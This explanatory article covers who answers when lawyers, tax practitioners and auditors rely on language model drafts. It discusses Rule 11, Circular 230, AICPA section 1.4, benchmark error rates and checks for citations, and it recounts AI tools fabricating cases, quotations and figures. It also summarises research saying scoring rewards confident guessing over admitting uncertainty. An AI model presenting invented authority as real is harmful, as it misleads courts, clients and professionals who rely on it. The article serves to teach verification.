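# Reasonable reliance on AI output by lawyers, tax practitioners and auditors

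## Who answers for a professional's work

Lawyers, tax practitioners and auditors sell work that other people act on without redoing it. They have never done all of that work themselves. Junior staff draft it, software does the sums, and each profession has rules on when the person in charge may rely on the result. Many professionals now also use language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which produce text by predicting what is likely to come next. These models write fluently but sometimes cite a fabricated authority, meaning a court decision, statute, quotation or other source that does not exist. Who answers for a fabricated authority now depends on rules written about relying on assistants, experts and calculators.

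In a hypothetical case, a machine-tool maker asks its law firm how much of a legal settlement it may deduct from its taxable income. An associate has a language model draft the answer. The draft cites a Tax Court decision that does not exist and puts the deduction at $610,000, though the client's records support only $160,000. A tax partner skims the memo, signs it and sends it to the client. The client claims the $610,000 and, at the 21% corporate rate, underpays its tax by $94,500. A year later, in the client's federal lawsuit against the former owner of the business, one of the firm's litigators attaches the memo to a motion and repeats the citation and the figure in the argument. The opposing lawyer cannot find the decision.

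### Four forums

Nobody in this story lied. Four bodies can judge the memo, and they differ on whether carelessness alone is enough to hold someone responsible. The table gives each body's position under US rules.

| Forum | Who brings the case | Fault needed | Who bears the burden | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The court that received the filing (Rule 11) | The opposing party, or the judge unprompted | Carelessness: no reasonable inquiry before presenting the paper. Some appeals courts want something close to bad faith when the judge acts unprompted | The opposing party on its own motion; on a judge's order, the lawyer must show why there was no violation | Whatever is enough to deter: a payment to the court, the opponent's fees, non-monetary orders |
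| The professional regulator (here the IRS, under Circular 230) | The IRS, against the practitioner | Wilfulness or, for some duties, recklessness or gross incompetence | The IRS, with stronger proof for heavier sanctions | Censure, suspension, disbarment from IRS practice, a monetary penalty |
| The tax authority (accuracy-related penalty) | The IRS, against the client | Negligence, or a substantial understatement of tax | The client, to show reasonable cause and good faith | 20% of the underpayment |
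| A negligence suit | The client, against the firm | Carelessness that caused a loss | The client | Damages |

In court, the lawyer who presents a paper answers for it. Under Rule 11 of the federal *Rules of Civil Procedure*, that lawyer certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that the legal contentions have a basis in law and the factual ones a basis in evidence. The certification here is false on the law because of the missing decision and on the facts because of the $610,000. A 1983 amendment removed wilfulness as a condition for discipline, so an honest litigator who never looked the case up can still have broken the rule. An opponent who wants sanctions must serve the motion and then wait 21 days before filing it, and the litigator can end the matter by withdrawing or correcting the paper in that time. A judge who raises the problem unprompted need not offer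 that chance, which is one reason some appeals courts then require more than carelessness. The law firm normally shares responsibility with its litigator, but the rule forbids monetary sanctions against a represented client for an unfounded legal contention.

The regulator requires much more fault before it punishes a practitioner. Circular 230, the Treasury regulations for those who practise before the IRS, requires due diligence, competence and reasonable care in written advice. The Treasury's *Violations subject to sanction* allows the IRS to discipline a practitioner for a wilful violation of nearly any of the circular's rules. Recklessness or gross incompetence is enough for only four of them, which include competence and written advice but not the general duty of diligence. Circular 230 describes reckless conduct as "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care". Skimming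 one memo may not meet that description, but a habit of skimming probably would. The IRS must prove its facts on the balance of the evidence for a censure or a suspension of under six months, and by clear and convincing evidence for any heavier sanction. A monetary penalty cannot exceed the gross income the practitioner earned from the conduct.

In June 2026 the IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility issued guidance on generative AI, which Peck describes in *Can Your Tax Advisor Use AI?* as the office's first on the subject. *IRS Sets Introductory Guidelines on AI Use for Tax Professionals* (Bramwell, 2026) reprints it in full. The guidance tells practitioners to verify the facts, citations and calculations in AI output. It does not change the fault threshold, but a partner who has been told in writing to read the cases will find it harder to claim that failing to read them was a slip.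 The firm's lawyers also answer to their state bars, and judges sometimes refer them there.

In this story, the tax authority mainly pursues the client, whose return was wrong. The accuracy-related penalty is a fifth of the underpayment, here $18,900 on top of the $94,500. In *Neonatology Assocs., P.A. v. Comm'r of Internal Revenue* (2000), a U.S. Tax Court dispute over deductions for employee benefit plans, one medical practice owed $1,620 in extra tax for 1992 and a $324 penalty. A client who shows reasonable cause and good faith still owes the tax but does not have to pay the penalty.

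That leaves the client's own claim against the firm. The client must show that the firm fell below the standard of care, the level of skill and care a court expects of a professional accused of negligence, and that this failure cost the client money. The $94,500 is usually not part of the loss, since the client would have owed it anyway. The loss does include the cost of correcting the return and any penalty the client could not avoid, so a client that successfully contests the tax penalty has less to claim from the firm. Some disputes never reach a judge. The IRS guidance describes how Deloitte Australia gave the Australian government a report with invented quotations from a judge and references to nonexistent reports, and reportedly settled by refunding part of its fee.

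The United Kingdom has counterparts to all four forums. The regulator is the Solicitors Regulation Authority or, for many audits, the Financial Reporting Council, and the tax authority is HM Revenue and Customs. An auditor's work is less often attached to a motion, but investors as well as clients may sue over it.

### Three rules about reliance

The litigator, the tax partner and the client can all say that they relied on work done by someone or something else. Reasonable reliance means using another's work without redoing it, where a careful professional would have done the same. The law treats a claim of reliance in three different ways, and much confusion about AI comes from quoting one rule where another applies.

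Relying on someone else's work does not relieve a litigator of responsibility for a court paper. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a party who signs a court paper has a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" to certify its truth and reasonableness, judged by an objective standard. "Nondelegable" means that the signer remains answerable for that duty no matter who or what does the work. However, the committee that drafted the 1983 amendment to Rule 11 wrote that the amount of inquiry a court can reasonably expect may depend on how much time the signer had, or on whether the signer depended on another member of the bar. Reliance can therefore affect how much checking was reasonable, but it cannot transfer the duty to someone else. The committee's note will be of little help to a litigator who had a year and a legal database to check the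 work.

The law allows a tax partner to rely on a source that the partner chose and checked with care. Circular 230 presumes that practitioners were diligent when they relied on another person's work and took reasonable care in "engaging, supervising, training, and evaluating" that person. Its rule on written advice is stricter, making reliance on someone else's advice unreasonable if the practitioner knew, or should have known, that the opinion was unsound or its author unqualified. Both provisions refer to a person. A firm can evaluate software and supervise its use, but the presumption as written does not extend to a machine. The partner in the story has a weak case either way, because the partner barely read what the associate handed over.

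A client who relied on a qualified adviser can have a full defence, meaning one that removes the whole penalty. The leading authority is *United States v. Boyle* (1985), in which the U.S. Supreme Court dealt with an executor who blamed his lawyer for a late return. In a passage quoted by the tax law firm Wood LLP, the Court called it reasonable to rely on an accountant's or attorney's advice on a matter of tax law, because most taxpayers cannot spot an error in it. Under the U.S. Tax Court's *Michael S. Oros v. Commissioner* (2012), the taxpayer must show that the adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise, that the taxpayer supplied the necessary and accurate information, and that the taxpayer actually relied in good faith on the adviser's judgment. In the Ninth Circuit's *Knappe v. United States* (2013), a taxpayer who had trusted his accountant about a filing deadline lost,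 because finding out the date was his own responsibility and took no expertise. According to The Tax Adviser, a professional journal, the most important factor is the taxpayer's own effort to get the tax right. The machine-tool company gave the firm accurate records and took its advice on a real question of law, so it looks fairly safe, unless someone there should have noticed that the deduction was nearly four times what its own books supported.

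Courts accept no excuse from whoever signs a filing. Regulators and negligence law allow a professional to rely on sources chosen and checked with care. Tax penalty law gives the full reliance defence to the client.

### Why a language model invents a source

All three rules were developed for people and ordinary tools, and a language model makes errors differently from either. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text. Given some words, the trained model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text; the program selects one, adds it, and repeats until the answer is complete. This process does not include looking up facts, so when the text is true, it is because training made true continuations likely.

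This works very well for many things because language is full of patterns, such as spelling and the form of a legal citation. But some facts follow no pattern. Nobody could work out from the name *Neonatology* that the case begins on page 43 of volume 115 of the Tax Court's reports. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of fact using birthdays. It compares writing a true statement with the easier task of sorting true statements from false ones, and proves that a model's rate of false output after the first stage of training is at least roughly twice its error rate at sorting, less some corrections that are usually small. Where there is no pattern to learn, the model sorts poorly and so must also write false statements. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least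 a fifth of birthdays wrong. Citations to obscure decisions look like the same kind of fact, although the paper does not test them.

The researchers asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a title that sounded right for the field, but none gave the correct title or year. A fabricated authority is a similar error, in which the chatbot gets the form right because the form follows patterns but guesses the content.

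Later training only partly teaches a model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore one that sometimes answers "I don't know". Fabrication is not inevitable on their account, because a model could avoid it by declining to answer whenever it was unsure. But their argument does explain why a model presents an invented case in the same confident tone as a real one.

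The wrong figure in the memo can have a similar cause. One model from early 2025 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK"; the correct answer is 1. Many products now pass arithmetic to a calculator or a short program, but the model may still enter the wrong numbers.

If a programmer enters the wrong rate in ordinary tax software, the program makes the same mistake on every return with the same input. An accountant can reproduce the error, the vendor can correct the line of code, and the firm can work out which returns it affected. A language model has no single line of code to correct, and it usually selects its words partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Kalai and colleagues asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, with an instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.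 Developers can switch off most of the randomness, but the model then repeats its guess, and a small change in the question's wording may still produce a different one. A right answer yesterday is therefore weak evidence that today's will be right, even to the same question. Disagreement between repeated answers is a warning sign, and researchers have used it to detect fabrications.

Legal and tax publishers have responded with retrieval. The product searches a database of real documents and gives the passages it finds to the model, which writes an answer from them, usually with links. This helps a great deal with the problem of nonexistent cases and gives the reader sources to check. But the search can return the wrong case, and the model still generates its answer by prediction. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a representative of Lexis, one of the two big US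 legal databases, on the kinds of false citation the company sees: a citation to nothing, an invented case name attached to a real but unrelated citation, an invented quotation from a real case, and an invented holding credited to a real case. Retrieval works best against the first two. A model given the right decision can still misstate what the court held, and that error is harder to catch because the link works. A 2025 study that the library cites put the error rates of such research tools at 17% to 33%.

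Legal databases can be wrong too. When a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, he attached one of the fabricated decisions they had cited to his opinion as an exhibit. Lexis and Westlaw both added the full text of that decision, with working links to other invented cases, and took a few days to remove it.

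## Deciding whether a tool can be relied on for a task

Lexis and Westlaw both carried an invented case for a few days, so a professional who refused to rely on any source that might be wrong could not work. A professional can instead decide how far to trust a particular tool for a particular job. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the national body for American accountants, has a written rule for that decision. It adopted the rule in May 2023 as section 1.4 of its tax standards, the *Statements on Standards for Tax Services No. 1–4*, and the rule took effect in January 2024. The standards bind every AICPA member who does tax work, and many state licensing boards have adopted all or part of them.

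### What section 1.4 allows

Paragraph 1.4.2 defines a tool as a resource used in providing tax services. Tools include tax preparation software, research publications, search engines, statistical models and artificial intelligence, so the same rule covers a printed tax guide and a chatbot. Paragraph 1.4.3 calls for "appropriate professional judgment and professional care" from a member who relies on a tool. Paragraph 1.4.4 states, "A member may reasonably rely on tools used in providing tax services". The Tax Adviser's *Tax ethics and use of generative AI systems* points out that Circular 230 has no equivalent provision.

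Under paragraph 1.4.4, a member who uses a tool also remains bound by every other professional duty. An accountant may therefore check a chatbot's answer carefully and still be unable to put it on a return. For a federal income tax return, section 2.1 of the standards generally requires a good-faith belief that the position has at least a realistic possibility of surviving a challenge. An AICPA member preparing the machine-tool maker's return would have had to decide whether to rely on the model's draft at all, and then whether a $610,000 deduction met that standard.

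Under explanatory paragraph 1.4.7, the member takes reasonable steps to determine that the tool suits its intended use, and remains responsible for the finished work. Under 1.4.8, a tool may improve the member's understanding of a tax issue but must not replace the member's judgment. The Tax Adviser's *Technology and tax standards* applies these paragraphs to a chatbot and a spreadsheet. Accepting a chatbot's answer to a client's tax question without review is not reasonable, because the accountant has exercised no judgment. The accountant should test the answer's logic, confirm its sources and review how the law applies to the client's facts. Using a chatbot to review the accountant's own conclusion may be reasonable, provided it draws on proper sources and does not merely repeat the accountant's view. A spreadsheet's standard functions probably need no detailed review.

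In the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed AICPA tax standards address new concerns* (2022), David Holets, who chaired the drafting group, explained that tax professionals had no written standard allowing them any reliance on software. The group wanted to protect accountants, but Holets added that reliance on software alone would still not be an adequate defence. The group published its draft in January 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and Holets's example of a proper review reflects that. In his example, the accountant compares the taxable income on the finished return with the figure one would expect from the client's accounts. This check works well for a calculation but does little for a legal citation, because an invented case looks just as one would expect a real case to look.

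### A procedure in seven steps

*SSTS 1.4*, a 2025 column in The Tax Adviser written with small practices in mind, lists questions to ask about a tool. The main questions form a procedure when arranged in the order a practitioner would ask them.

1. Look at the source. Subscription software from a well-known company deserves more initial trust than a tool from an unknown developer, partly because the subscription pays for upkeep. A sole practitioner can read reviews, ask colleagues and watch a demonstration.
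2. Find out how updates arrive. A tax tool goes stale when the law changes, and even a good vendor may not keep up with a retroactive change. A sole practitioner can install updates promptly and set dates for checking that none is missing. With a language model, the vendor may also change the model behind an unchanged product name, and old test results may then no longer hold.
3. Test the fit to the task. The tool may be good enough to start a piece of research but not to finish it. A sole practitioner can try it on a couple of dozen past matters with known answers. Hundreds of trials need a firm.
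4. List the known faults. Some programs lack certain forms, some questionnaires never request a fact that matters, and linked programs can carry last year's income into this year's estimate without anyone noticing. A sole practitioner can learn of many such faults from other users, while a firm can also keep its own log.
5. See whether the tool can answer "not found". Anyone can do this, for instance by requesting a decision that does not exist.
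6. Match the tool to the people who will use it. A sole practitioner has only one person's competence to judge. A firm has to train its staff and may need to restrict some features to those with the training.
7. Set a control for failure, in proportion to the harm a failure would do. If software collects signatures and files returns automatically, someone should check on fixed dates that every signature page came back and that the tax authority accepted every return. A sole practitioner can keep such a schedule but cannot supply a second reader.

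A tool that cannot keep client data secure fails before any of this begins. Audit firms turn similar steps into a formal tool approval.

The published guidance is weakest on the third step. The Tax Adviser's *Tax ethical standards in data protection and reliance on tools* works through three imaginary practices, and in each the accountant's confidence rests largely on favourable reviews from other practitioners and on a subscription research library. One accountant plans to run sample computations on planning software that contains an AI tool, which is better, but the column does not give a number. If a tool gets 20 randomly chosen test questions right, its true error rate could still be as high as 14% (at the usual 95% confidence level). Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without an error. A large firm can run that many for its most common tasks, but a sole practitioner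 has to rely on tests run by someone else.

A larger buyer can also demand a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report, in which an independent accountant examines a supplier's controls. The Tax Adviser raises this possibility but does not settle whether section 1.4 requires it. A SOC report is useful evidence on matters like data security, but it does not measure how often the product misstates Tax Court holdings.

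### Measured error rates

The error rates of 17% to 33% that the UNC Law Library cites come from Magesh and colleagues, who tested an earlier generation of products. Vals AI, which evaluates AI systems, compared newer products with lawyers in its October 2025 study, *VLAIR*. It put 200 questions on US law, contributed by law firms, to three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT, and lawyers from a US firm who could use any resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the mark, the quality of the cited sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, the products scored 78% to 81%, against 71% for the lawyers according to a release by Alexi. Scores fell by an average of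 14 points on questions involving more than one jurisdiction, though ChatGPT's did not.

These marks are not error rates, because partly right answers earned partial credit and the lawyers seem to have lost marks for being brief. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, so the published scores may overstate how well legal AI tools perform overall. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The study is still useful evidence that a tool need not be nearly perfect before anyone may rely on it, since the lawyers who worked without AI were not nearly perfect either.

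A tool with high average accuracy can still perform badly when the right authority is missing. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested this with 5,314 passages from US court opinions. For each passage, a model had to pick which of five holdings the court was citing a case for, or answer that none of them fitted. In 1,670 items, Demir had replaced the correct holding with one from another case, so the right answer was "none". Six ordinary language models picked a holding in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini, an old model) of those items; Claude Haiku 5.5 picked one in 81%. These were mostly small, cheap models at low reasoning settings, so the strongest models may do better.

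A more cautious tool can also reject more correct answers. Demir also tested Jev, a specialised model that returns a probability for each option and writes no text. It picked a wrong holding in only 30% of the altered items, but it answered "none" in 26% of the items that did have a correct holding. Combining two models worked better. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a second specialised model gave the same answer, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of all items to 9.4%, while the share sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a false citation is than an unnecessary lookup, and for a court filing it is surely many times worse.

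Tax calculation is easier to score, because each line of a return has one right amount. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 51 fairly simple federal returns and gave them all the data they needed. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 81% of the lines right but 32% of the returns entirely right. An early mistake makes every later line that depends on it wrong. Some mistakes were tiny. For a taxable income of $26,000, Claude Opus 4 calculated a tax of $2,789 from the percentage brackets, but the IRS instructions require taxpayers at that income to use a printed table, which gives $2,792.

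Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, ran much newer models on the benchmark's 51 returns, this time for tax year 2025. The table shows the share of returns that were entirely correct.

| Model | Calculating alone | With web search | Running a program the model wrote and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 92.5% |

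The first column is surprisingly close to the 2025 result, given how much the models have improved at other things. This may be partly because Congress changed some of the 2025 rules, which would also explain why web search helped. The last column shows the results when each model instead wrote a program from the IRS forms and instructions, using the better of two repair methods. The researchers ran the program on sample returns with known answers, had the model repair it where the results differed, and only then ran it on the 51 test returns. So a model that is unfit to calculate a return can still be fit to write software that does, and the finished program behaves like ordinary tax software.

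Even with a score of 100% on 51 returns, the true failure rate could be almost 6%. The test returns also covered only 73% of the branches, the alternative paths a calculation can take depending on the taxpayer's facts. Han and colleagues compared 50 lines of a program by Claude Opus 5.5 with a human-written version and found that seven gave different results for some inputs. Six of the errors were in the model's version, and the seventh was in the human version, which gave certain widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit where the instructions allow $200,000.

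### Why a better tool still needs checking

A legal document fails if a single citation is false, so the error rate per citation understates the risk to the document as a whole. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 drafting prompts to eight successive default models of the free version of ChatGPT and looked up the more than 8,000 citations in the responses. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if its name and reference did not match. The rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. All of these rates would be higher if they included misquoted and misdescribed cases. OpenAI has since released newer models, so the rates are best read as examples of what a user may face.

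If each citation has probability *p* of being false, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* citations is false is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a brief with 30 citations this gives:

| Chance that each citation is false | Average number of false citations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 2.0 | 87% |
| 1.23% (GPT-4o, mid-2024) | 0.4 | 31% |
| 1% | 0.3 | 26% |
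| 0.1% | 0.03 | 3% |

Errors cluster, since a model that gets one point wrong often gets the next wrong too. For a given error rate, clustering lowers the chance that an answer contains at least one error, but the effect may be small. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems that combine a language model with retrieval. The best one, built on GPT-5, answered questions about the EU's data protection regulation with about 18 factual claims per answer. Only 1.5% of the claims were wrong or unsupported, but 20% of the answers contained at least one such claim, compared with the 24% expected if errors were independent.

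A more accurate tool reduces the number of errors far more than it reduces the work of finding them. If 0.1% of citations are false, a reviewer has to check 1,000, on average, to find one false citation. In 100 briefs with 30 citations each, about 97 briefs will contain no false citation, but nobody can tell which ones without checking them all. A firm that files that many briefs a year without checking should expect about three false citations, each of which could lead to a sanction.

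The remaining errors may also be harder to catch. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, does the most damage when a reviewer has found nothing wrong for months and has little reason to expect an error today. Suppose a tool gets 1% of citations wrong and the reviewer catches nine in ten of the errors, so that 0.1% of citations are wrong and get through. If the next version gets only 0.2% wrong but the reviewer has relaxed and catches half, 0.1% still get through. With retrieval, more of the remaining errors are misdescriptions of real cases. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models put more citations in each document and cite less famous cases, which take longer to verify.

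The size of this effect in practice is unknown. Williams (2026) notes in *From Process to Evidence* that existing studies of legal AI measure how often tools fail, but not how serious the failures are or how readily a reader notices them. Williams also points out that no review of a draft can reveal that it leaves out the controlling decision. Every citation in the draft may be perfect, and the only way to discover the omission is to do the research again.

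A second AI tool can do some of the checking, though it needs testing like any other tool. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs, added some misstatements produced by language models, and gave the AI checkers access to legal databases and web search. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors. It caught 95% of the altered quotations but only 53% of the wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. About 59% of the passages it flagged were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8, in a different setup, raised far fewer false alarms (24%) but found only 63% of the errors. Roughly a quarter of the citations in the test material contained an error. An ordinary brief would have far fewer errors, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags.

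### Whether "reasonable" is too vague

Section 1.4 sets no acceptable error rate and no minimum number of tests. According to The Tax Adviser, the section generally provides no bright-line tests, and the journal's column on generative AI raises the question of what "reasonable steps" means for a tool that keeps changing. An accountant may therefore learn what was reasonable only after a mistake, when a disciplinary panel decides.

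Williams makes a similar criticism of the legal profession's rules. Under the American Bar Association's ethics opinion on AI, how much a lawyer should check depends on the tool and the task, so the lawyer needs to know how well each tool performs each task. Williams examined the rules and guidance for New York's courts and found repeated calls for error rates and lists of unsuitable uses, which nobody has produced. The institutions instead prescribe training, checklists and human review. Legal aid programmes, which are among the poorest offices in the profession, are advised to track their own error rates. Official approval can also mislead, because when the New York court system clears a tool for its judges and staff, it means that the tool is technologically safe, not that it suits any given task.

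The usual argument against fixed rules is that they would go out of date. Holets made this argument about the companion standard on data protection. Its drafters chose "reasonable efforts" over a list of required measures because technology keeps advancing and a sole practitioner cannot do what a firm of 100 can. The ChatGPT figures support him. A rule that approved the free version in mid-2024 because of its 1.23% error rate would, a little over a year later, have covered a model that invented or mismatched citations five times as often. Similarly, banning language models from tax calculation because of the 2025 results might have kept accountants from using the programs that Han and colleagues produced.

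The reply is a sound objection to lists of approved products and numerical limits, but some fixed duties do not depend on the model. A professional can open every authority before citing it, record which version of a tool passed which tests and when, and test again when the vendor changes the model. None of these duties would have become outdated since 2023, and a standard could impose them while keeping "reasonable" for the rest. Better drafting would not settle how much testing is enough, because the evidence is missing. Williams wants computer scientists to supply it through shared measures of error, regularly updated benchmarks, and test kits that an office can run on its own confidential files. The test kits would matter most to sole practitioners, who cannot run 300 trials every time a vendor changes the model.

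## Checking a legal document before it is filed

A lawyer may not be able to run 300 trials on a research tool, but can look up the 30 authorities cited in a brief. Courts expect lawyers to do this no matter how accurate the tool is, and a lawyer who files a brief in a US federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry.

### What a lawyer certifies by signing

Rule 11(b) covers every pleading, written motion and other paper that a lawyer presents to a federal court. The lawyer certifies that the paper has a basis in law and evidence and no improper purpose, such as harassment. A legal argument may also rest on a serious case for changing the law, and a factual claim may await further investigation if the lawyer identifies it as likely to find support. Denials of the other side's factual claims need a similar basis. Presenting a paper includes advocating it later, so a lawyer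 who discovers after filing that a cited case is invented cannot safely keep relying on it at the hearing.

The lawyer certifies all this only to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, so a lawyer who checked properly and was still wrong has not broken the rule. Sincere belief does not excuse a failure to check, because the inquiry is judged objectively, against what a reasonable person would have done.

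In *Business Guides*, a publisher of trade directories had planted false entries, known as seeds, to catch copiers. It told a court that it had found ten of its seeds in a competitor's directory. The judge's law clerk spent an hour telephoning the businesses listed and found nothing wrong with nine of the ten entries. Business Guides had apparently believed its own claim, and argued that a client with a lawyer should answer only for bad faith. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to four. A later amendment limited the certification to lawyers and parties without a lawyer, but the objective test remains. It suits fabricated citations well because a court can easily show that a search would have taken a minute, without having to prove what the lawyer believed, which is rarely possible.

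England has no equivalent certificate for a skeleton argument, the written outline of a party's legal case. The duty comes instead from the profession's conduct rules, according to *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a consultation paper by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales. Barristers and solicitors must not mislead the court or advance points that are not properly arguable, and the council considers it a breach to rely on a fictitious case. In New South Wales, the Supreme Court also requires lawyers who use AI to prepare written submissions to verify, in the submissions themselves, that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant to the proceedings.

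### How much checking the ethics rules require

In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies its model ethics rules to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, because each state sets the rules that bind its own lawyers, but courts and state bars cite it widely. Under the opinion, the duty of competence requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do, but not to become experts in the technology. They may breach that duty if they use the tool's output without an appropriate degree of independent verification.

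How much checking is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who has a model summarise a large set of contracts. If the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller sample against the contracts themselves and found them accurate, reading the whole set may be unnecessary. A lawyer may also need to check less when using a product built for legal work, especially one that has worked well for them before, or when using a tool for a discrete task like generating ideas.

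Lawyers owe a duty of candour to the court, so they can rely much less on sampling to check AI output they plan to file. Before submitting the output, they must review it, including the citations, and correct any errors, including misstatements of law or fact, misleading arguments and the omission of controlling authority. A lawyer may therefore sample contract summaries for a client's internal use and still have to check every citation in a brief, even if the same tool produced both.

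State authorities have mostly added warnings and detail to lawyers' existing duties. The Florida Supreme Court amended the comments to its bar rules on competence, confidentiality and supervision to warn lawyers to take care with generative AI, as Florida's Eighteenth Judicial Circuit (2026) noted in an order. New York's state court system now expects anyone who prepares a court paper with AI to understand the tool's limits, under a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Federal appeals courts have applied those duties to a wider range of errors. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered a lawyer to explain quotations, citations and assertions that the underlying cases did not support.

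### Real cases and false quotations

The clearest account of what lawyers must check is the Sixth Circuit's decision in *United States v. Farris* (2026), an appeal against a criminal sentence. The trial judge had increased John Farris's sentence for his leading role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload trial court documents to CoCounsel, an AI product from the company behind Westlaw, and CoCounsel drafted the opening brief. Howe worked on the draft for six hours and prepared the reply brief the same way. The judges first became suspicious because the opening brief's file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

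The three authorities that troubled the judges were real, but the brief attributed a quotation to each that did not appear in it, and the judges could find nothing similar in any relevant source. The brief also misdescribed two of the decisions. It said the court had reversed a similar sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony* the court did set an increase aside, but over a point of counting unrelated to Farris. The brief said there was no evidence that Anthony had directed anyone, although Anthony had conceded that he had.

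Howe admitted that he had not adequately checked the draft. He had practised for 40 years without discipline and said he was unfamiliar with the program. The judges appreciated his candour but held that citing real authorities did not excuse him. They also held that lawyers must examine every citation, even when a trusted legal publisher supplies the tool. They removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. Farris, who had done nothing wrong in the appeal, had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

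*Farris* narrows the allowance that Opinion 512 makes for specialist products. A firm may have good reason to trust a legal research product more than a general chatbot when looking for ideas, but once the output is going into a brief, someone has to open just as many citations with either tool.

### Five checks

A litigator can run five checks on each citation, in order. The early checks are quick, and if a citation fails one, the later checks are pointless.

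1. The authority exists. Search a legal database for the citation itself and confirm that the name, court and year match. This exposes an invented case, and also an invented name attached to the citation of a real one. It would have caught the nonexistent Tax Court decision in the machine-tool maker's motion. It would have caught nothing in *Farris*. A failed search needs a second look, since free databases lack some unpublished decisions, and a successful one is not quite conclusive either, given that Lexis and Westlaw briefly carried an invented decision from *Mata*. The court's own docket can settle a doubtful case.

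2. The quotation is exact. Open the decision and search for a few distinctive words, because brackets and omissions can hide a true match from a search for the whole sentence. Then confirm the page and make sure that the words are the court's own and do not come from a dissent or from an argument the court went on to reject. This check would have caught all three quotations in *Farris*. It misses any error in a paraphrase, and it misses an accurate quotation that means something else in context.

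3. The case supports the proposition. Someone has to read the decision for this. The outcome alone would have exposed the claim about *Washington*, but not the one about *Anthony*, where the outcome was as the brief described and only the reasons were wrong. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, another Sixth Circuit case, the lawyers cited a decision about frivolous claims that in fact concerned which city's rates should set a lawyer's fee, according to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026). Even a careful reading of one decision cannot reveal what later courts did to it.

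4. The authority is still good law. A citator, such as KeyCite on Westlaw or Shepard's on Lexis, lists later decisions that cite a case and flags those that reversed, overruled or criticised it. A warning flag may concern a different point in the same decision, so the lawyer has to read the later case too. The absence of a flag is weaker evidence than it looks. A new statute or a higher court's ruling can undermine a decision without mentioning it.

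5. The facts match the record. Trace each factual statement to a page of an exhibit, transcript or earlier filing. The litigator in the machine-tool case would have found $160,000 in the client's records where the motion claimed $610,000. This check catches figures and events that a model has altered or invented. It does not reveal a damaging fact that the draft leaves out, and it cannot show that the record itself is true.

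None of the five finds authorities that the draft omits. Williams pointed out that any review of a draft has this gap. The lawyer therefore also has to research the question independently, preferably before reading the model's answer, and look for cases that favour the other side. English solicitors have a particular reason to do this, because they must tell the court about relevant cases they know of that are likely to affect the outcome.

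Howe's six hours of work on his draft show that editing is a poor substitute for these checks. Someone editing a paragraph looks at whether it reads well and makes the argument, and a false quotation tends to do both because the model generated it to fit. Checking citations as a separate job, with the sources open, is probably safer. The Sixth Circuit ordered Howe to supply a copy of every authority from Westlaw or Lexis, and to explain who wrote the briefs, whether AI was involved and how he had checked the citations. A lawyer who saves each decision while checking it, with the relevant passage marked, can respond to such an order in an afternoon.

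The opposing party may also check the document. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a challenge to a change in military health coverage, the plaintiff reported that a government lawyer's brief contained fabricated quotations and misstated the holdings of cases. The court checked the brief and agreed. One of the problem citations was to a real appeals court decision about an Army Corps of Engineers permit.

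### Checking citations with software

The lawyer in *Mata* tried to verify one of the cases he cited by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was. A chatbot with no access to a legal database has nothing to check a citation against, so its answer is only another prediction.

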